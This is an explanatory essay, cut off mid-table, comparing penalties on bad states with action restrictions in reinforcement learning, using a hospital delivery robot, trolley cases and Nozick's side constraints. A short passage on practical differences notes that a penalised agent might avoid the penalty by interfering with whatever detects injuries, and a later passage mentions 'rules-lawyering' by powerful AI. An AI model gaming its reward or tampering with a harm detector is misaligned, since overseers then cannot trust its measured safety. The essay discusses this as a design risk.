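# Penalising reinforcement learning agents for entering bad states

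## States, actions and penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, set by the designer, that the agent receives after each action. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The agent will also do harm along the way if the harm barely reduces its reward, and designers have two broad ways to prevent this. They can penalise the agent for bringing about bad states of the world, such as an injured patient, and leave it to work out how to avoid them, or they can restrict which actions it may take, whatever the results. The choice resembles an old division in moral philosophy between judging conduct by its outcome and judging it by rules.

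### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define one as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state is a description of the world at one time step, as complete as the agent's model allows. An action is what the agent chooses at that step, and it affects which state is likely to come next.

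The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. This matters for penalising states because a designer cannot attach a penalty to injuries if the description of the hospital omits them.

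A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, either as a fixed choice or as a set of probabilities. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a single trip. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over everything chance might do. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

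G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0 the agent maximises only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting is usually used to keep the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, but it also shrinks distant penalties. At γ = 0.9, a penalty on the second step is multiplied by 0.9 and one on the sixth step by about 0.59.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines through a hospital. It receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and a penalty of 1 for each step. The short corridor takes 2 steps, and the robot injures a patient there with probability 0.1. The long corridor takes 6 steps, and the probability of injury is 0.01. An injury can happen only on the last step of a route and ends the episode without a delivery, so the robot receives the penalty for every step whether or not it injures a patient. The robot can also park, for a return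 of 0. The episodes are short enough not to need discounting.

| Choice | Steps | Chance of injury | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Long corridor | 6 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 10 − 6 = 3.9 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the short corridor and injures a patient on about one trip in ten. Its reward function has no term for harm to the patient, so the robot loses only the delivery reward when it injures someone. This expected loss is 1 on the short route and 0.1 on the long one. The long route therefore saves 0.9 in lost deliveries but adds 4 in step penalties. A large enough penalty for injuring someone would give the long route the higher expected reward.

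### Three forms of reward

Textbooks write the reward function as R(s), R(s,a) or R(s,a,s′), where s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the state that follows. The choice of form determines which of these a penalty can depend on.

Under R(s), the reward depends on the state alone. If the state "patient injured" has a reward of −c, the robot receives −c on arriving there from either corridor, whether it drove into the patient or the patient tripped over it while it stood still. Under R(s,a), the designer can penalise the robot for entering the short corridor, but the penalty applies whether or not an injury follows. Only R(s,a,s′) depends on both the action and its outcome, so the designer can penalise an injury that follows driving on but not one that follows braking. R(s,a,s′) still covers only a single step, so a designer who wants to treat an injury differently because of something the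 robot did five steps earlier has to include that earlier action in the description of the state.

Designers can often convert one form into another. Abel and colleagues note that R(s,a,s′) always reduces to R(s,a) if one averages over the possible next states. If we treat the delivery robot's choice of corridor as a single action, a penalty of c on injury becomes an average penalty of 0.1c for choosing the short corridor and 0.01c for choosing the long one. The best policy is the same under both forms as long as the probabilities of injury don't change. If the long corridor fills with patients during visiting hours, the penalty on the injured state still penalises the robot for each injury, but the penalty on the action reflects the old risk until someone revises it.

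A reward function R(s,a) can also be converted into R(s) without changing which policies are optimal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig set this conversion as Exercise 17.6 in their textbook on artificial intelligence, and a U.S. Naval Academy course problem on the same conversion includes a hint that additional states may help. The difference between penalising states and penalising actions therefore depends partly on how much the designer includes in the state.

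In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them but lose the game. This advice favours penalising outcomes, but the chapter does not follow it strictly. In another example, a robot arm gets a small negative reward for jerky movement, which penalises how it does the task.

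### Outcomes and rules in moral philosophy

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act itself or, in some versions, of a related rule or motive. On this view, a past promise matters only because of what will happen if the agent breaks it. The definition doesn't specify which consequences are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Nobody believes this theory, but it is consequentialist because it makes rightness depend only on consequences.

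Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory, and Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form. Utilitarians identify the good with pleasure, happiness, the satisfaction of desires or welfare in some other sense. Classic utilitarians add up the good of everyone affected, giving equal benefits equal weight whoever receives them. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the largest net total of good among those available. A utilitarian might therefore tell a lie to save a life.

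Deontology is the family of theories that judge choices by whether they conform to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar versions forbid some choices however good the consequences, even when one wrongful choice would prevent several others of the same kind. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use "constraints" for prohibitions such as those on lying, torture and killing the innocent, which may require a person not to bring about the most good. (Robert Nozick called them "side constraints".) Some deontologists hold constraints to be absolute, while others would let them give way to avert a catastrophe.

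### Whether maximising reward makes an agent a utilitarian

Using reinforcement learning can seem to commit designers to judging actions by their outcomes. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reward-maximising agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, one who counts only pleasure and pain. The agent treats its reward, which it did not choose, as the signal of what is good, just as the utilitarian treats pleasure and pain. Both choose each action by estimating how much it will add to a total over time. Roff expects the theory's familiar defects to reappear in machines. For example, a person who jumps a queue because she values her own time more may come out ahead by her own calculation, but queuing breaks down if everyone reasons this way. She suggests that designers look to constraints on an AI's actions, as philosophers did before them.

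In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel cites Roff's comparison but draws a more cautious conclusion. He thinks reinforcement learning will probably be easier to align with theories that share its maximising structure, such as act utilitarianism, and that it is less obvious how to align it with non-consequentialist theories.

Roff's comparison holds for the form of the calculation but leaves out what the agent adds up, which need not measure anyone's welfare. The delivery robot's reward counts deliveries and steps. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns 1 for each empty drink can it collects, which is closer to maximising the number of goats in Texas than to Bentham's utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, and the delivery robot satisfies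 only some of them. It maximises a sum, but it gives no weight to pleasure or pain and does not consider the people it affects, let alone consider them equally. Roff recognises that much depends on the design of the reward function, so her argument is best read as a warning about a style of reasoning. It does not show that choosing reinforcement learning gives an agent a utilitarian concern for welfare.

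An ordinary reward may not be a moral standard at all. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, read it as the agent's self-interest and argue that morality needs its own reward function. Relative to either function, they say, a reward makes a single action good or bad to some degree, whereas an action is right if it belongs to the optimal policy. Each step the robot takes down the corridor has a reward of −1, so it is bad taken alone but right as part of a profitable delivery. They also see a weakness in using a single number, because it allows for only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, while people usually weigh several. A penalty for injury has this weakness because it puts a patient's injury and the robot's lost time on the same scale.

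Knoks and Slavkovik apply their reading to "Cake or Death", a toy dilemma that Abel and colleagues took from earlier work by Armstrong. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 if cake is right, killing earns 3 if death is right, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The agent may also ask first without losing any reward. If the two possibilities are equally likely and future rewards are not discounted, asking and then following the answer earns 2 on average, against 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. Abel and colleagues present asking first as the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that, under this reward function, killing three people is the morally right act whenever the answer is "death". An agent that correctly maximises its reward will therefore kill them when it gets that answer.

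Maximising reward does not commit the agent to one moral theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory its own function of state, action and next state, which they treat as the counterpart of a reward. The best policy according to a theory is the one that maximises the sum of that function's values. Because the function depends on the action, a deontological version can score harm that the agent causes as worse than harm that it fails to prevent, whereas a utilitarian version would usually score them the same. A designer who wants to add the two functions together needs a common scale, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no clear way to put such different theories on one, and they suspect that none exists.

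Experiments with language models also indicate that the moral theory lies in the reward rather than the algorithm. *MoralReason* (2025) used one reinforcement learning method to train models on written dilemmas, and the models shifted towards utilitarian or deontological answers depending on which framework the training rewarded. Virtue ethics was harder to instil. The experiments tested only answers to dilemmas, which are very different from conduct in a hospital corridor.

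*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a survey by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), classes a paper as deontological if its system has norms written into it, even if the agent then maximises a utility function. It classes papers without such explicit rules as consequentialist, so that label is something of a default. About a dozen papers fall under each label.

### Penalties, budgets and restrictions

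A designer who wants the delivery robot to stop injuring patients can use a state penalty, a budget or an action restriction. A bad state is one the designer wants the agent to avoid. A state penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives for entering a bad state, whatever action led there. A budget is an upper limit on the expected number of visits to bad states, or on the probability of visiting one, and an absolute bar requires that probability to be zero. An action restriction removes or forbids certain actions in certain states, whatever their outcome.

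Penalties, budgets and action restrictions change different parts of the decision process. A penalty on injury changes a robot's reward function but still lets it take any route. A budget leaves the reward function unchanged and rules out any policy that makes injuries too likely. An action restriction removes an option, such as entering a short but risky corridor, from the robot's available actions.

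*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates requirements from the reward. The reward describes the agent's mission, and a logical formula expresses the norms it must respect, such as the privacy of certain spaces. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy the formula. Success at the mission cannot make up for breaching the norms, because the two are never added together. Vishwanath and colleagues describe constrained methods in general as teaching an agent to avoid unethical states or policies, which covers limits on both outcomes and conduct.

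Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot includes both a penalty and a restriction. The robot's battery charge is either high or low, and the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3. This penalises an outcome, so the robot may still search on a low charge if the cans it expects to find are worth the risk. The restriction applies to recharging when the charge is already high. Sutton and Barto considered this foolish and left it out of the actions available in that state, so the robot cannot do it, whatever the reward.

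## What state penalties and action restrictions each permit

Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 100 for each injured person to the delivery robot's reward. The expected return of the short corridor falls from 7 to −3 and that of the long corridor from 3.9 to 2.9, so the robot takes the long corridor. It would do the same if the hospital banned it from the short corridor and set no penalty. The two methods lead to the same choice here because the banned corridor is also where most injuries happen, but their results differ when a banned action would prevent harm.

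### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick described this disagreement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about rights might try to minimise rights violations, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", because it adds up violations across society much as a utilitarian adds up welfare. In an example from LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, this view would allow an official to punish a person he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights.

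Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a person, A, who can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. On Nozick's view A must not kill B. By refraining, A complies with the constraint, even though W then breaches it three times.

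Lecture notes from Pomona College explain why Nozick sees no conflict between a duty not to kill and a duty to protect the innocent from killers. In their example, a sheriff can save ten innocent people from dying in a riot by executing one innocent person. Nozick forbids the sheriff to kill but does not require him to prevent others from killing, so only one constraint applies. The sheriff may still save the ten if he can do it without violating anyone's rights.

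A side constraint also rules out trade-offs within one person's own conduct. According to the University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a person must not violate a constraint now even if refraining means he will violate it many times later. Someone whose goal was to minimise his own violations would violate it now.

A state penalty has the same structure as what Nozick calls a utilitarianism of rights. A robot penalised for injuries adds up the expected injuries and accepts one to avoid two. An action restriction has the structure of a side constraint, since the robot cannot take the action however much good it would do. The parallel is only structural. Nozick's constraints protect people's rights, while a hospital might ban a robot from a corridor because the floor is wet.

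### A runaway cart

Suppose a loaded cart is rolling down the short corridor towards a patient. If the robot stays out, a patient is injured with probability 0.8, and this figure includes the robot's own small risk of injuring someone in the long corridor. If the robot enters the short corridor, it blocks the cart and the probability falls to 0.1. An injury from the cart does not interrupt a delivery by the long route. With a penalty of 100 per injured person, the returns are:

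| Choice | Chance of injury | Return before penalty | Expected penalty | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.1 | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Long corridor | 0.8 | 3.9 | 80 | −76.1 |
| Park | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | −80 |

The penalty now sends the robot into the short corridor, though it kept the robot out when there was no cart. The robot didn't need to be told about carts, only to have a model of the hospital good enough to predict what the cart would do.

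A robot banned from the short corridor takes the long one. In ten such incidents, about eight patients would be injured, compared with about one if the robot entered the short corridor each time. Here, the ban that the hospital introduced to prevent injuries causes the robot to allow more of them.

Few deontologists would defend this result. Blocking a cart doesn't use anyone, and it could violate rights only through the remaining risk to patients in the corridor, which is far smaller than the risk it replaces. The fault lies in the hospital's rule, which bans a place because of what usually happens there. The hospital could add an exception for runaway carts, but someone would have to think of it beforehand, and then of exceptions for fires and collapsed patients.

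### One bystander or two

Now suppose the robot can save two people from injury only by knocking down a bystander. Deliveries and steps have too little effect on the return to matter here. Knocking down the bystander has a return of −100, and holding back has a return of −200. The penalty therefore does more than permit the robot to knock the bystander down, because an agent that maximises its return will always choose the option with the higher return.

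A larger penalty would not stop the robot from hitting the bystander. At 1,000 per injured person, the return is −1,000 if it hits the bystander and −2,000 if it doesn't, so it has an even stronger reason to do so. A ban on striking people does prevent this, but the two others are then injured.

This is the sheriff's choice with smaller numbers. The Pomona notes describe two utilitarian replies to the sheriff case. Utilitarians can first deny that executing an innocent person would produce the most good, since the example leaves out the other bad effects. If told to take the facts as given, they can accept that one death is better than ten. The first reply applies to a robot only if its designer has included those other effects in the reward. Patients might avoid a hospital where robots knock people over for the general benefit, but the delivery robot's reward covers only deliveries, steps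 and injuries.

A state penalty also works somewhat like a price, and Nozick himself considered putting a price on rights violations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in one chapter of his book he allows people to cross some of the boundaries set by others' rights without consent, provided they fully compensate the victim. Where compensation is impossible or very difficult, as it is for killing, they need consent. The robot's penalty does not meet the compensation condition, because the robot's reward falls by 100 but the bystander receives nothing.

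### The dispute over whether constraints are paradoxical

If striking people is bad enough to forbid, it seems strange that the ban forbids the one act in the bystander case that would leave fewer people hurt. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would minimise the number of equally objectionable acts and have no other morally relevant consequences.

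The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the puzzle to two assumptions. One is that an act is wrong because its typical results are bad. The other is that bad results add up across people, so three killings are worse than one, and that should settle what to do. Nozick rejected both. A person may reasonably accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gains. When one person suffers so that others benefit, the person who suffers gains nothing. On this view, the escape of two strangers cannot offset the bystander's injury.

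Nozick's argument has gaps. A utilitarian can reply that reducing harm is rational wherever the harm falls, and that prudence within one life is a special case of this. The encyclopedia describes Nozick's material as suggestive but not compelling. It also says he never properly explains why rights should prevail over welfare in every case except perhaps a "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) says he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people are separate may limit how freely their interests can be traded without ruling out every trade.

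*In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) offers a different defence. A constraint against harming the innocent forbids a person from harming them, but does not give that person the goal of minimising the number harmed. Refusing to harm one to save several does not frustrate a goal the person lacks, so it is consistent with the idea that rational people pursue their goals as well as they can. The article uses the same point against Derek Parfit, who argued that a morality of constraints defeats itself because everyone's aims are worse achieved when everyone obeys. His argument assumes that constraints give people aims such as minimising the number harmed.

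The article also denies that constraints can be explained by the value of some state of the world. It criticises Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, who appeal to the value of being inviolable, meaning having a moral status that forbids others to sacrifice us. Nagel accepted that this value would have to outweigh some increase in the risk of actual harm. In the bystander case, a visitor who is equally likely to be any of the three people faces an increase from a one in three chance of injury under the penalty to two in three under the ban.

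The paradox raises a question about how to justify a constraint, but it doesn't make the constraint hard to compute. A robot can have both a penalty for injuries and a ban on striking people, and it then looks for the highest return among the remaining actions. Because this robot has the goal of reducing injuries, its designers cannot use the article's defence. They have to explain why they gave it that goal but banned one way of pursuing it.

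### Harm the agent causes and harm it allows

The ban on striking people distinguishes harm that the robot causes from harm that it fails to prevent. A penalty on the state "patient injured" applies however the injury came about, so it gives the robot a reason to rescue people. The hospital may or may not want this from a machine that carries medicines.

A designer can reproduce both bans with a narrower penalty that applies only to people whom the robot itself injures. In the cart case, assuming that the remaining risk in the short corridor comes from the robot, the returns are then −3 for the short corridor and 2.9 for the long one, the same as if there were no cart, so the robot stays out of the short corridor. In the bystander case, the robot receives a penalty of 100 for knocking someone down and none for holding back, so it holds back.

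The narrow penalty, which counts only injuries the robot causes, still isn't a side constraint. Suppose the robot's brakes are failing, and it can either steer into one person now or roll into two people in a moment. The penalty makes it steer into the one, because it would otherwise injure two people itself. A ban on steering into people forbids this, even though two people are then hurt.

| Rule | Runaway cart | One bystander or two | Failing brakes |
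|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every injured person | Blocks the cart | Knocks down the one | Hits the one |
| Penalty for people the robot injures | Stays out | Holds back | Hits the one |
| Ban on the action | Stays out | Holds back | Does not steer into the one |

Applying the narrow penalty requires a test for whether the robot caused an injury. The test has to compare what happened with some other course of events, called the baseline, and choosing that baseline is a problem in itself.

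Ecoffet and Lehman gave both kinds of score to agents in small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley towards two people by standing on a switch, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes. The push receives a heavier deontological score, in line with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect.

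| Choice | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

An agent with only the deontological scores does nothing, however many people are on the track. If a designer added the two columns, the totals would be −5, −3 and −X, and the agent would divert the trolley once X passed 3. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that the two scales are comparable, so they tested voting systems instead, in which each theory's influence depends on its credence, the designer's degree of belief in it.

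In Nash voting, the algorithm gives each theory an equal budget of votes and learns to spend them in the way that best serves that theory. The agent nearly always followed the theory with the higher credence. It pushed the man or did nothing and, apart from minor artefacts, never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. In variance voting, the algorithm rescales each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary. With this method, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were similar, and did so more readily as X grew.

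An option the agent never chooses can distort variance voting, which matters to anyone who combines penalties with scores for conduct. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simple trolley problem, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent never chose it, but its presence changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extreme score stretched the utilitarian scale, so the difference between one victim and several counted for less. Nash voting was unaffected. Neither system contained a ban, since the deontological theory could be outvoted, so the experiments show how hard it is to merge two sets of scores but provide little evidence about side constraints.

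Self-driving cars raise the same choice. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines two penalties for a car that can no longer brake in time and must keep straight, swerve left or swerve right. The utilitarian penalty grows with the number of pedestrians hit. The "Kantian" penalty is −100 for any swerve that injures someone and 0 for everything else. With five people ahead and one to the left, the car swerves under the utilitarian penalty and drives straight on under the Kantian one.

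The Kantian penalty applies to harm caused by active steering, which is broader than Mbrice and colleagues' description of it as a penalty for using a pedestrian as a means. A car that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth is penalised, although it has not used the sixth person to save the others, who would have been just as safe if the lane had been empty. The penalty is also the same whether the car swerves into one person or ten.

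Both penalties were off by default, and the reported results do not test them. The team built 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and trained the car's policy mainly on a reward learned from two people's judgements of which behaviour was more ethical. The policy matched the casualty-minimising answer in only 42.5% of test scenarios. Without the human judgements, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm and that the policy learned this preference.

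That explanation is plausible, because many people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. But the policy sometimes swerved right and never swerved left, even though left was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A general dislike of active harm would not obviously produce that difference, so a failure in training may account for part of the result. The Kantian condition cannot serve as a comparison, because its correct answer was always to keep straight. Because the study had only two raters, it is best taken as a warning that people who judge outcomes may bring the distinction between acts and omissions back into a reward meant to exclude it.

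### Practical differences

A penalty on injuries covers ways of causing them that the designer never imagined. The robot might tip over a shelf, trap a patient in a lift or block a resuscitation team's route, and the penalty applies if the resulting injury appears in the state. A list of banned actions covers only the actions on it, so it can leave the robot another way to cause the same harm. For example, the robot might be banned from entering the short corridor but still be able to push a trolley down it.

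The same openness means the robot may also find unforeseen ways of avoiding the penalty, such as knocking down the bystander or interfering with whatever detects injuries. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a single reward covering several moral considerations encourages agents to exploit the measure. They also criticise rules and constraints as brittle when a situation is ambiguous or changes over time. Their paper is a critique and a research agenda, so it does not measure how often either problem occurs.

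Penalties also depend on prediction. In the cart case, the robot enters the short corridor whenever it estimates that the chance of an injury would otherwise be above about 0.07, because above that the long corridor's return falls below −3. If a faulty sensor reports a runaway cart when the true chance of injury is 0.02, the robot enters the short corridor and raises the risk to 0.1. A robot banned from the corridor only has to track where it is. But some bans also require prediction. To obey a ban on striking people, a robot has to predict whether its next movement will hit someone.

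Checking whether a robot has obeyed a ban is easier than checking whether it has responded properly to a penalty. If a log of its positions shows that it entered the corridor even once, it broke the ban. A single injury is much weaker evidence against a robot with a penalty, because even the best policy in the cart case injures a patient one time in ten. Even telling a risk of 0.1 from a risk of 0.01 takes long observation. A robot with a risk of 0.1 would complete thirty trips without an injury about 4% of the time, and a robot with a risk of 0.01 would do so about 74% of the time. An inspector can also examine the robot's predictions, but then has to judge whether they were reasonable.

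### A ban in a simulated rescue

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured the downside of a ban in a simulated search and rescue. Their agents follow plans and do not learn by reinforcement, but they face a similar choice. Each of 1,000 random scenarios had a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five 4-by-4 hazard zones. A user assigned the agent one victim to rescue. The agent could carry two victims at once, and victims could no longer be saved after 45 units of time.

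An "amoral" agent pursued only the assigned victim. A "deontic" agent did the same but avoided hazard cells. A "utilitarian" agent pursued the assigned victim but also picked up others nearby if this raised a score. The score added 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person aboard, and subtracted 100 for each death and smaller amounts for hazards and time. A fourth agent combined these detours with the ban on hazards. A fifth, called "dutiful", behaved like the fourth but made a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

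When hazard cells caused no delay, the amoral agent rescued the assigned victim every time and the deontic agent did so in 81.1% of scenarios. The agents differed only in the ban, so the ban prevented about 19 rescues in every 100 scenarios, probably because some victims were inside the hazard zones. Five zones of 16 cells can cover up to a fifth of the grid, which is close to the share of victims lost. If so, the agent left behind the people in the most dangerous places because of the ban, much as an agent banned from the corridor has to abandon the patient in front of the cart.

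The order reversed when each hazard cell added five units of time. The deontic agent then rescued the assigned victim in 81.3% of scenarios, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent, which drove straight through the hazards and often arrived too late. Here the ban made up for poor planning. An agent that accounted for the delay could have avoided the hazards without a ban whenever avoiding them was quicker.

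The utilitarian agent rescued its assigned victim in only 63.3% of scenarios, even when hazards caused no delay. This is weak evidence against judging by outcomes, because the agent compared its present score only with its score just after picking up another victim, and so could miss the assigned victim's later death. A reinforcement learning agent that maximised its return over the whole episode would count that death. The dutiful agent's extra check supplied some of this foresight. It rescued the assigned victim in 81.1% of scenarios and saved 1.54 people per scenario overall, against 50.7% and 1.36 for the agent that combined detours with the ban but lacked the check.

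None of the three agents with the ban had a violation in any scenario, which the researchers could establish by counting entries into hazard cells. To compare rescues, they needed averages and confidence intervals over the 1,000 scenarios.

### Choosing one or combining them

A ban suits harm that comes from a few recognisable actions that are almost never worth taking, especially if the agent predicts badly or an outside inspector has to certify the agent. If harm can arise in many ways, a penalty is suitable, provided the agent can foresee the harm and the designer can detect it. A ban alone will not make the agent prevent harm from other causes.

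The hospital can also use both. With a penalty of 100 for every injured person and a ban on deliberately driving into people, the robot blocks the cart and leaves the bystander alone. A wider ban on entering the short corridor would stop the robot from blocking the cart, so much depends on how narrowly the designer draws the ban. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a similar arrangement for more complex agents, in which a "deontic guard" removes unacceptable actions before another part of the system chooses among the rest. They present this as a concept and have not tested it.

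D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that advanced systems following standard forms of deontology need not be especially safe. He grants that deontology looks promising because many versions contain strong principles against harm, while standard consequentialism recommends dangerous acts when they maximise expected utility. But moral conduct and safety are different properties. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers is safe but behaves badly, and a system might follow a moral theory perfectly and still endanger people.

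Where the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first. One of his reasons is that designers can usually reverse a safety measure but could not reverse human extinction. Another is that nobody can be certain a system has the right moral principles or applies them correctly.

D'Alessandro's argument concerns powerful systems guided by a complete moral outlook, which must be able to evaluate almost any action they might take. A ban on one corridor is far more modest, but his reason for that requirement also applies to short lists of rules. If an agent's rules cover only two of its four options, it must choose between the other two on some other basis, which for the delivery robot is the reward. In a reply to comments on an earlier draft, he also agreed that powerful AI could be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", or obeying the wording of a rule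 in ways its author did not intend. He added that the wording alone does not determine how a deontological agent acts.

### What to call a ban on bad states

Researchers disagree about which moral theory these methods represent. Ghasemi and Crowley associate deontology with constraints, formal specifications and monitoring, and consequentialism with the design of rewards. By that standard, the "Kantian" penalty for self-driving cars is consequentialist, because it is a term in a reward. The "deontic" rescue agent is also hard to classify, because it changes its next action if another would lead to a higher-ranked state.

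The strictest restriction is a ban on reaching certain states by any means. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, class it as deontological. They distinguish a forbidden state, which nothing can outweigh when outcomes are certain, from a state with negative utility, which enough positive utility can outweigh. Other work in machine ethics classes the same kind of ban under divine command theory, the view that acts are wrong because God forbids them, since the agent has to accept a list of prohibitions without question.

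Kolker and colleagues tested their approach on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and other students' loan records show which book would help. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 but uses the other students' data without their consent. The system recommended the book when only passing the exam counted, but not when the researchers added a breach of data protection as a forbidden state.

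In the library example, the act of recommending and the forbidden state always occur together, so we cannot tell a rule about conduct from a rule about outcomes. The delivery robot example separates the two. When outcomes are uncertain, Kolker and colleagues' procedure counts a forbidden outcome against an action only if an alternative was less likely to lead to it. If "patient injured" is the forbidden state, the robot should block the cart, because this cuts the chance of injury from 0.8 to 0.1. The supposedly deontological rule therefore agrees with the penalty, while a ban on the corridor gives the opposite answer.

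A ban on the state gives no answer in the bystander case. Someone is injured whatever the robot does, and because the forbidden state is either true or false, the ban does not distinguish between one person being hurt and two. A penalty favours knocking the bystander down, while a ban on striking people rules that out.

A ban on states resembles a deontological side constraint in that no benefit can justify an exception, at least when outcomes are certain. But like consequentialism, it applies to what happens rather than to what the agent does, so it lacks the concern with one's own acts that led Nozick to forbid A to kill B. The label "deontological" could therefore mislead a buyer. A hospital that reads it in a robot's specification might assume that the robot will never knock one person down to save others, and should ask the supplier whether the rule forbids the act or only the injury.

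## Rewriting an action rule as a penalty on states

A penalty on states can reproduce a ban on striking people if the state description includes what the robot has just done. Russell and Norvig's exercise turned a reward for actions into a reward for states by adding states, and the same method works for prohibitions. The robot that knocked down one bystander to save two did so because its state recorded only who was hurt.

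### One extra bit

To rewrite the rule "never strike a person", the designer first defines the act in terms the robot's software can detect, such as driving forward with a person in the way. The designer then adds one bit to the state, set to 1 if the robot did this on the step just taken and 0 otherwise. A ward with two injured people is therefore a different state when the bit is 1 than when it is 0. The designer then attaches a penalty, say 1,000, to every state in which the bit is 1, so the reward still depends only on the state, as in R(s).

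In the bystander case, leaving out deliveries and steps, the returns are now:

| Choice | Penalty of 100 per injured person | Penalty of 1,000 on the bit | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock down the bystander | −100 | −1,000 | −1,100 |
| Hold back | −200 | 0 | −200 |

The robot holds back if the bit is penalised, whether or not injuries are penalised too. A robot with both penalties would still strike one person to save twelve, because holding back would then incur a penalty of 1,200. Moderate forms of deontology similarly allow a constraint to be broken to prevent a catastrophe. A hospital that wants no exceptions has to make the penalty on the bit larger than the penalty for any harm the robot could prevent.

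The robot's choice also depends on how the act is defined. In the runaway cart case, blocking the cart leaves a 0.1 chance that the robot accidentally injures someone in the short corridor. If the bit records only deliberate strikes, a robot with both penalties still blocks the cart, for a return of −3. If the bit records every collision, the return falls to −103 for the short corridor and to −86.1 for the long corridor, where the chance of such an accident is 0.01. Parking, with a return of −80, is then the best choice, and the cart probably hits the patient.

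A bit that stayed at 1 for the rest of the episode would also cause problems. If the robot received the penalty on every later step, an early strike would lead to a larger total penalty than a late one. If it received the penalty only once, a second strike would add no further penalty. Resetting the bit after each step avoids both problems.

The method works for any rule that leaves at least one permitted action in every situation. The designer records in the state whenever the robot takes a forbidden action, and sets the penalty above the largest amount by which the rest of the reward could differ between two episodes. A robot that always obeys never receives the penalty, and one that disobeys even once loses more than it could gain, so any policy with the highest return obeys the rule. Without a penalty for injuries, the delivery robot's best possible episode is worth 8 and its worst −6,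 a difference of 14, so a penalty of 15 would be enough.

### Rules about sequences

Some rules concern the order of actions, which a bit about the last step cannot capture. Suppose the robot may visit both the isolation ward and the nursery but must disinfect its wheels in between. Neither ward is a bad state. The designer can track the rule with a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events occur:

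| Current record | Robot enters isolation ward | Robot disinfects | Robot enters nursery |
|---|---|---|---|
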